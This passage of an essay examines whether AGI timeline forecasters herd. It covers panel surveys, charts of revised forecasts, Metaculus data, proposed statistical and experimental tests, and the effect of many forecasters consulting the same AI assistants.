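The impression that everyone moved together comes largely from people who publish their revisions. Results from a fixed panel show a different pattern. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to estimate AI's impact on society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The scale rated credit cards a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10.

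The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. That is about 40 people up and 29 down, a split that isn't very surprising even if each person was equally likely to go either way. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.9 points, two to four times the average rise.

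The averages moved in the direction one would expect from shared news, but most of the change was individual, and there is little sign of herding. Newcomers can't explain the rise, because the institute compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones.

The comparison is limited, however, because the question repeated in both surveys asked the panel about impact, not when AGI would arrive. The panel has also forecast AGI's arrival, with a median of 2050 among the experts, but not as part of that question. Someone can move their AGI forecast from 2034 to 2031 without changing their view of 2040. The surveys were also nine months apart, so a panellist who grew more sceptical in autumn 2025 and returned to their earlier view in the new year would seem not to have moved.

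### The chart in which everyone moved earlier

In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch, a company that builds AI tools for research and forecasting, plotted successive forecasts by thirteen well-known people, Metaculus and itself from 2023 to April 2026. Most dates moved earlier until early 2025. Benjamin Todd was the only one who moved his date earlier during 2025, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

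Shared news could easily produce this pattern. So could the way FutureSearch made the chart, at least in part.

To make the chart easier to read, FutureSearch rounded the dates of people's forecasts to four points: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. Suppose one person revised in August 2025 and another in January 2026, after trying the new coding agents and reading the first person's forecast. The chart would show both revisions in late 2025, as if they were simultaneous responses to the same events. Readers couldn't tell who revised first or that the second person had new evidence.

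Rounding can also make a mixed record look unanimous. FutureSearch acknowledges that some revisions shown in late 2025 happened in January 2026. If someone moved their AGI forecast later that January, the chart would group that revision with the 2025 shifts toward later dates, leaving only shifts toward earlier dates in 2026.

FutureSearch also looked for people who had published at least two specific dates with some indication of their uncertainty, and people who haven't changed their minds have less reason to publish again. Suppose twelve people reconsider their forecasts one spring, and six move earlier, four stay where they are and two move later. If the four don't publish again and the two don't publish until summer, the chart will show six revisions that spring, all to earlier dates. Several of the people in the chart also work together, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, so even a complete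 record wouldn't contain fifteen independent judgements.

Inconsistent definitions can also make a forecast shift look larger than it was. FutureSearch looked for forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but it accepted definitions that were only roughly similar, and some forecasters changed theirs over time. In January 2026, Lifland gave a median of early 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. By April, he had moved the first to mid 2030 and the second about a year and a half earlier. A chart that used the harder milestone in January and the easier one in April would show a shift of four and a half years.

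The AI Futures Project later made a less obvious change to its question. In August it decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, and some hadn't thought much about it. Anyone who had allowed for a government slowdown would have to publish an earlier date under the new rule, even without any news about AI.

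Even a genuine joint revision may come from correcting a mistake in a model that several forecasters rely on, which can shift all their forecasts at once, much as a new laboratory result would. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He attributed the July change partly to corrections to his group's model, and the November change to early results from a new one.

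FutureSearch concluded from the chart that forecasters who expect to shift to earlier dates soon should do so now, because good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. This is sound advice for someone with a good reason to expect the shift. But if forecasters expect it only because others have been moving earlier, and those others reason the same way about them, each revision becomes a reason for the next, and a small piece of news could produce a large shift.

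### After the results of autumn 2026

By autumn, forecasters had another reason to revise together, because most of them had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that AI had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

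Todd had made the same kind of mistake. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fade, so Todd had often chosen a forecast halfway between the two. Many people could have made that compromise independently, and all of them would have underestimated progress once the faster trend continued.

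Forecasters surprised by the same news need not revise by the same amount. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), written in August, scored ten predictions made that January and found that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than the author had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. The author did not think this required automatically raising the probabilities of the most extreme milestones, partly because tasks that are easy to specify for a forecast are also unusually easy for AI. Wiblin had reacted similarly to an earlier mathematical breakthrough, having already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics.

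The clearest joint revision of the autumn came five days after METR's report on Anthropic. All six forecasters in the AI Futures Project's new update expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed progress. This is roughly AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the six, had put the chance of such AI before 2029 at only 50%.

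Lifland and colleagues' explanation of the change shows how one number could bring six people together. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. It then returned to its old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance, so this step discarded more than 96% of his simulated futures. If two forecasters with different expectations both discard nearly all their simulated futures because they conflict with the same number, the futures they have left may be quite similar.

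The six therefore had a good reason to converge without deferring to one another. But an outsider shouldn't treat them as six independent forecasters, because they wrote the update together, used the same model and relied on the same estimate, so an error in that estimate would affect all six. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true acceleration was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which converts a doubling to 1.7 times, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

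People outside the group changed their views too. Mowshowitz reported that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. These are different events, so we can't tell from these forecasts how closely Patel and Christiano agree. The two had also recorded a long conversation. Patel may have changed his mind because of METR's report, Christiano's arguments or both, and those arguments could have been good reasons to change it. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics, so the shift was far from unanimous.

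Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position over the following days. One reason was that much of Anthropic's acceleration might have come from having more computing power for experiments. If so, the report was weaker evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. By 22 November, less than three weeks after METR published, Tadepalli was arguing publicly against expecting superintelligence in 2027. A survey in the first week might therefore have counted Tadepalli as persuaded by the report, although Tadepalli would have been a dissenter by the end of the month.

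## Which herding tests can be run before AGI arrives?

Most of the tests economists use on stock analysts need either an outcome or a record of which other forecasts each person had seen, and AGI forecasts don't yet provide either. Some of these tests have workable substitutes. Researchers can also ask AGI forecasters in advance how a given piece of news would change their dates, which separates the effect of news from copying more directly than any statistic computed afterwards.

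| Test | What it needs | Position for AGI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors | Many outcomes, and a consensus older than each forecast | No outcome yet, but short-range AI questions can stand in |
| Revisions | Dated forecasts by the same people, and the consensus each had seen | Metaculus dates every forecast, but not everyone looks at the consensus |
| Before and after a news release | A survey already under way when the news arrives | This happened by chance in May 2026 |
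| Forecasts stated in advance | A named result, and each person's date with and without it | Possible now |
| Randomly hidden consensus | A panel or website willing to hide it | Possible now, but people can look elsewhere |

### Short-range questions as a substitute

People who forecast AGI often also forecast benchmark scores or company revenues, and they find out within a year whether they were right. If someone habitually exaggerates her disagreements on those questions, she may do the same with her AGI date.

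Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

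The S statistic falls below one half when people herd. A researcher who had all the individual answers and used the survey's own median as the consensus could never find herding this way, because S can't fall below one half when all the forecasts share one consensus and one outcome. Pooling the questions wouldn't help, since each question has as many answers above its median as below it.

The test would need an earlier consensus that respondents had seen before answering, and many more questions. Only seven of the survey's questions asked for a number other than a probability. If each question counts as one observation, the test would need about a hundred to distinguish an S of 0.4 from chance.

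She would also have to know which reference scores each respondent had seen. The organizers updated some of them several weeks after the survey opened, because OpenAI had announced its o3 model. The score for FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and the score for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 55% to 71.7%. Epoch AI noticed that some people who expected slower progress on SWE-bench Verified had reasoned from the old score. An early respondent who disagreed with a late one may simply have started from an older score.

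Even a good test on short-range questions might not show how people forecast AGI. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Benchmark questions don't test the private judgement that matters most to their AGI dates.

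Incentives also differ, because a good one-year forecast earns its author credit within a year, while a good forecast of AGI may earn none for decades. AGI forecasters therefore have less reason to put accuracy ahead of looking sensible or interesting today. *Mantic Monday* makes a similar point about prediction markets, which work badly for questions where almost all the new information will arrive in the far future. It suggests looking at the long-range forecasts of people with the best short-range records. That wouldn't have helped much in the 2025 survey, because people with early and late dates for human-level AI were about equally accurate.

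The wording of an AGI question can also make a herding test meaningless. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists in what year more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Other panellists' opinions are part of that outcome, so someone who moves her date because her colleagues have become more sceptical is answering the question correctly.

### What Metaculus shows and hides

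Metaculus is the most obvious place to try a revision test. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it scores forecasts by the exact time they were active, so it has to keep a dated record of each one. It also lets people reaffirm a forecast without changing it. A researcher could therefore distinguish people who reconsidered and kept their forecast from those who weren't paying attention, which published revisions alone don't show.

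Forecasters on Metaculus can usually see the median and quartiles of other people's forecasts, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023). According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site hides the community forecast when a question first opens, so that the first few answers don't influence everyone else's. Metaculus says this period lasts two or three days by default and can last weeks in tournaments. Users can also hide the community forecast from themselves. But a question about AGI stays open for years, so most people who revise their answers can see the consensus unless they have switched it off.

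A researcher testing for herding needs individual forecasters' records. In 2023, Metaculus launched a tool that let outsiders download aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. According to SkillsCat's *Metaculus API*, a third-party guide, only approved accounts can select forecasts by user. Even individual records wouldn't show who had looked at the community forecast, unless Metaculus logs page views as Estimize did.

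Aggregate forecasts can mislead because they can move when people leave. Metaculus gives an example in which three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community forecast falls from 60% to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. By default, the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. On a question open for twenty years, people who forecast in the same month could therefore all drop out two years later, moving the median without any news.

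If a forecaster's departure changes the median and the remaining forecasters then move towards the new one, they are probably following the number, since no evidence about AI caused the change. This test would work best on questions with few forecasters, where one departure can shift the median noticeably. It would have to exclude deliberate withdrawals, because they may be responses to news.

### Do Metaculus users copy the community?

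Metaculus's old scoring system gave forecasters a reason to copy the community median. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reported the opinion of one of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, that someone who mindlessly repeated the median could reach the top 100 within a few months. Metaculus stopped using the old system's points as its main score in late 2023, but Williams, who works there, acknowledged that copying the community forecast at all times would still earn a high score on one of the new measures. He said the hidden periods help somewhat and staff were monitoring users' behaviour. They had also considered a ranking that used only forecasts made before the community forecast appeared, and accuracy measures that left out forecasts at or very near it.

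A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts can hardly avoid rewarding some people for copying the community forecast. If someone knows nothing about a question, the community's forecast is her best estimate, and she should report it. She isn't herding in the narrow sense, but her forecast adds no information and can make the consensus slow to change. Suppose sixty out of a hundred people copy a median of 2036 and then forget about the question. If the other forty all move to 2031, the unweighted median will stay at 2036, so copying will have hidden a joint shift rather than caused one. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight.

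An informal analysis of 626 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, done while the site still used its old points system, found little sign of herding. The middle half of the forecasts barely narrowed as more people joined, from about 22 percentage points wide with four forecasters to 21 with thirty-two. It should have narrowed more if newcomers had mostly repeated the median. The community forecast also kept moving, by an average of about 7 points as the number of forecasters doubled from sixteen to thirty-two, and the direction of one move didn't predict the direction of the next.

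This is mild evidence against copying that increases as more people forecast. But the width would also have stayed the same if a fixed share of people had copied from the beginning. The analysis used aggregates, covered only the first quarter of each question's life, and excluded questions that looked more than a year ahead. One reader also found that people chose the median unusually often, even when it wasn't a round number. That could be copying, though the median is often the same as somebody's forecast.

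A better test would use the period when the community forecast is hidden. A researcher could take people who forecast during that period and see how they revised in the first day or two after the community forecast appeared, which is too short a time for much news to arrive. Some might still move closer to the median by correcting their own mistakes, so the researcher would compare them with users who had chosen to keep the community forecast hidden. If those who could see it moved closer by more, it probably influenced them. The comparison would overstate that influence if people who hide the community forecast are more independent to begin with.

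### A survey interrupted by news

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the record 80% time horizon for an AI model was 1.5 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the AI will succeed 80% of the time. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

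That jump was large by the panel's own standards. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expected a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so more than four fifths of the expected rise came in one day. People who answered on 9, 10 or 11 May could have known about the jump, while those who answered before 8 May could not. Nobody in either group could see the survey's results until it was over. Comparing the two groups would therefore give a rough estimate of how much the news moved people who hadn't seen how the rest of the panel reacted.

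Nobody assigned panellists at random to answer early or late. People who answer in the last few days may be busier, less interested or in need of a reminder. If many of them work at AI companies and already expected AGI early, the late group would give earlier dates even if METR had published nothing. The researcher could check whether people who answered late in previous surveys also gave earlier dates. For questions the panel had answered before, such as the one about AI's impact by 2040, she could compare how much each person's answer changed.

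The groups might also be too small. Suppose 220 people answered early and 40 late, and their AGI dates have a standard deviation of 15 years. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.6 years, so it would have to be around five years to be statistically significant. One benchmark result is unlikely to move the average AGI date that far. The comparison would be more likely to detect a shift in answers to the panel's questions about METR's time horizons.

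Early respondents had also heard part of the news. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* estimated the model's score before METR published its own figure. So a small difference between early and late answers might only show that METR's number added little to what people already knew. It wouldn't show that the model's abilities had no effect on their answers.

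### Asking for the revision in advance

A researcher can avoid much of this by asking forecasters for conditional dates before the news arrives. Suppose Sofia tells her that she would forecast AGI in 2034 if an AI completed a particular month-long research project by the end of next year, and in 2040 if none did. Sofia thinks there is a one-third chance that an AI will complete it, so her forecast today should be a third of the way from 2040 to 2034, which is 2038.

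An AI then completes the project, and Sofia publishes a new forecast, moving from 2038 to 2031. Before anyone had reacted to the result, she had said she would move to 2034. That accounts for four of the seven years, and the other three need another explanation.

Aina, Amelio and Brütt state the principle behind this comparison in *Contingent Belief Updating*. If someone follows Bayes' rule, her belief after seeing some news should equal her earlier belief conditional on that news. The answers also have to be means, because Sofia's two medians needn't average to her current median. The researcher can avoid this problem by asking for the probability of AGI before a fixed year.

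The remaining three years need not be due to copying. The AI may have finished the project in a day when Sofia had imagined it would take a month, or other news may have arrived in the meantime. She may also have misjudged how she would react. In an experiment, Aina and colleagues found that people treat evidence as less informative when they imagine receiving it than when they actually receive it. If AGI forecasters do this too, they might say they would move four years and then move six without copying anyone.

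The researcher should therefore compare these remainders across people. Suppose Sofia and two others said in advance that they would move to 2034, 2030 and 2026 if the result came, and all three see a new consensus of 2028 before they revise.

| Date stated in advance for this result | New forecast if the result impressed everyone more than expected | New forecast if each moved halfway to the consensus |
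|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 2030 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 2026 | 2023 | 2027 |

Sofia's forecast is the same in both cases, so we have to use the others' forecasts to tell the cases apart. If the result was more impressive than they had imagined, everyone gives a date three years earlier than planned. If they are moving towards the consensus, the person who had said 2026 gives a later date than planned, even though the news was good for AI.

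Noise could also move answers towards the middle, as it does in ordinary revision tests. To estimate how much of this movement to expect without any influence, the researcher could ask the advance questions twice, a few weeks apart, and measure how much the answers change when nothing has happened.

Even moving towards the consensus might be legitimate. Perhaps Sofia hadn't noticed that the AI solved the hardest part of the project without help, and the other forecasters had. If she read their analysis and found it convincing, she should have moved. Asking her why she moved would help, though people don't always know their reasons. The researcher could also show some forecasters only the others' new dates and show the rest only the arguments, with the dates removed. Forecasters who see only the dates and move as far as those who see the arguments may still be sensible, but they are relying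 on judgement they can't check.

Metaculus already has parts of this design in its conditional pairs, which ask how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. They work only with yes-or-no questions, but whether AGI will arrive before 2035 is such a question. Suppose Sofia had given a probability of 60% if the project succeeded and 30% if it failed. With a one-third chance of success, her overall probability should have been 40%. If she says 75% after the success, she had announced 20 points of the 35-point rise in advance. A researcher could make this comparison once the project succeeded or failed, without waiting for AGI.

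But if Sofia could see other people's conditional forecasts, they might already have influenced her advance answer. The remainder would then measure only the influence that came after the result. A private questionnaire would be better. The institute's panel came close to this in its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that panellists were asked to consider specific scenarios of AI progress for many of the questions. The questions were about risks, and a scenario covers much more than one named result, but the same panel could answer similar questions about AGI dates.

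Forecasters who use an explicit model have in effect stated some of their revisions in advance. Lifland and colleagues explain that the original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress an Automated Coder would require. Anyone could put a new METR result into the old version and see how far the predicted date moves. If the forecasters publish a much earlier date than the old version gives, they have changed the model or their own judgement, and they can say why. This comparison narrows down where later influence from other people could have entered, though it doesn't show that the forecasters built the model without such influence.

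### Hiding the consensus, and asking about something else

Da and Huang's work on Estimize included an experiment that hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users. Researchers could do the same with AGI forecasters. After a striking result, a randomly chosen half of a panel would see the new consensus before revising their forecasts, and the other half would revise without seeing it. Both halves would have the same public news, the same tendency to underrate hypothetical evidence and, on average, the same amount of noise.

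Suppose forecasters who saw the consensus gave AGI dates three years earlier than they had said they would, and those who didn't see it gave dates two years earlier than they had said they would. Seeing the consensus made a difference of one year on average, and something else caused the other two. Without the half who didn't see the consensus, the researcher might have attributed all three years to it.

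AGI forecasters often discuss their predicted dates, so hiding the consensus on one website won't hide it from everyone. If a third of the people in the hidden group had found it elsewhere, the one-year difference would imply an effect of about a year and a half. Random assignment also doesn't show whether the influence was excessive. The researcher would have to run the same experiment on questions that resolve soon and check whether seeing the consensus made people more accurate.

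A researcher could also ask forecasters about events that the news shouldn't affect. A new record in AI programming should change forecasts of automated coding far more than forecasts of when a robot will be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If people move both dates by the same amount, they may be responding to a general change of mood, or they may believe that better programmers will soon produce better robots. The researcher should therefore ask them beforehand which questions they think such a record would affect. A question unrelated to AI would more clearly identify people who become more excitable about everything, but it wouldn't detect those who follow other people's opinions only about AI.

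### When forecasters ask the same AI

Forecasts can also converge because many people consult the same AI assistant. Suppose the three forecasters at 2040, 2050 and 2060 each privately ask an assistant what a new result implies, and all get the answer 2035. If each moves halfway to 2035, their new forecasts are the same ones that following a famous forecaster or responding to the result itself could have produced. None of them has looked at another's forecast, so hiding the consensus wouldn't stop them from converging.

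Using different assistants may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

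This correlation is hard to interpret as evidence that the models use similar reasoning. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the shared outcome alone makes the three models' errors similar. If two forecasters who know nothing independently choose probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the questions resolve as yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would better show how much the forecasts have in common beyond the outcome.

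Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to follow AI. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community forecasts tended to move towards the forecasts that models later produced, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecasts also contained information about the outcomes, and people would have moved towards the truth anyway. After allowing for the outcomes, the community moved an estimated 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

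The test could easily have missed a real effect. Spiro calculated that if the true effect had been as large as the estimate, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and that a reliable answer would have needed about 500 questions. The test also covered only the first months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people can have relied on AI for forecasting, and it measured the influence of models that didn't exist yet. It is therefore weak evidence about whether AI assistants influence AGI forecasts in 2026.

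Another of Spiro's results suggests that people may have influenced the models instead. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus users overestimated probabilities in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. The models may have learned this habit from people's writing. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but that comparison used only 60 questions, and the change could easily have been chance.

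Forecasters who rely on the same assistant may each become more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasting, describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different AI models, but not in groups of copies of the same model. If people behave similarly, a panel whose members all consult one assistant could make better individual forecasts but learn less from comparing them.

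A researcher could ask forecasters which AI assistants they had used, or assign different ones at random, and see whether forecasts cluster by assistant. The researcher should also keep the assistants' answers, because an assistant that searches the web may repeat the Metaculus date for AGI to a forecaster who has avoided looking at the consensus.
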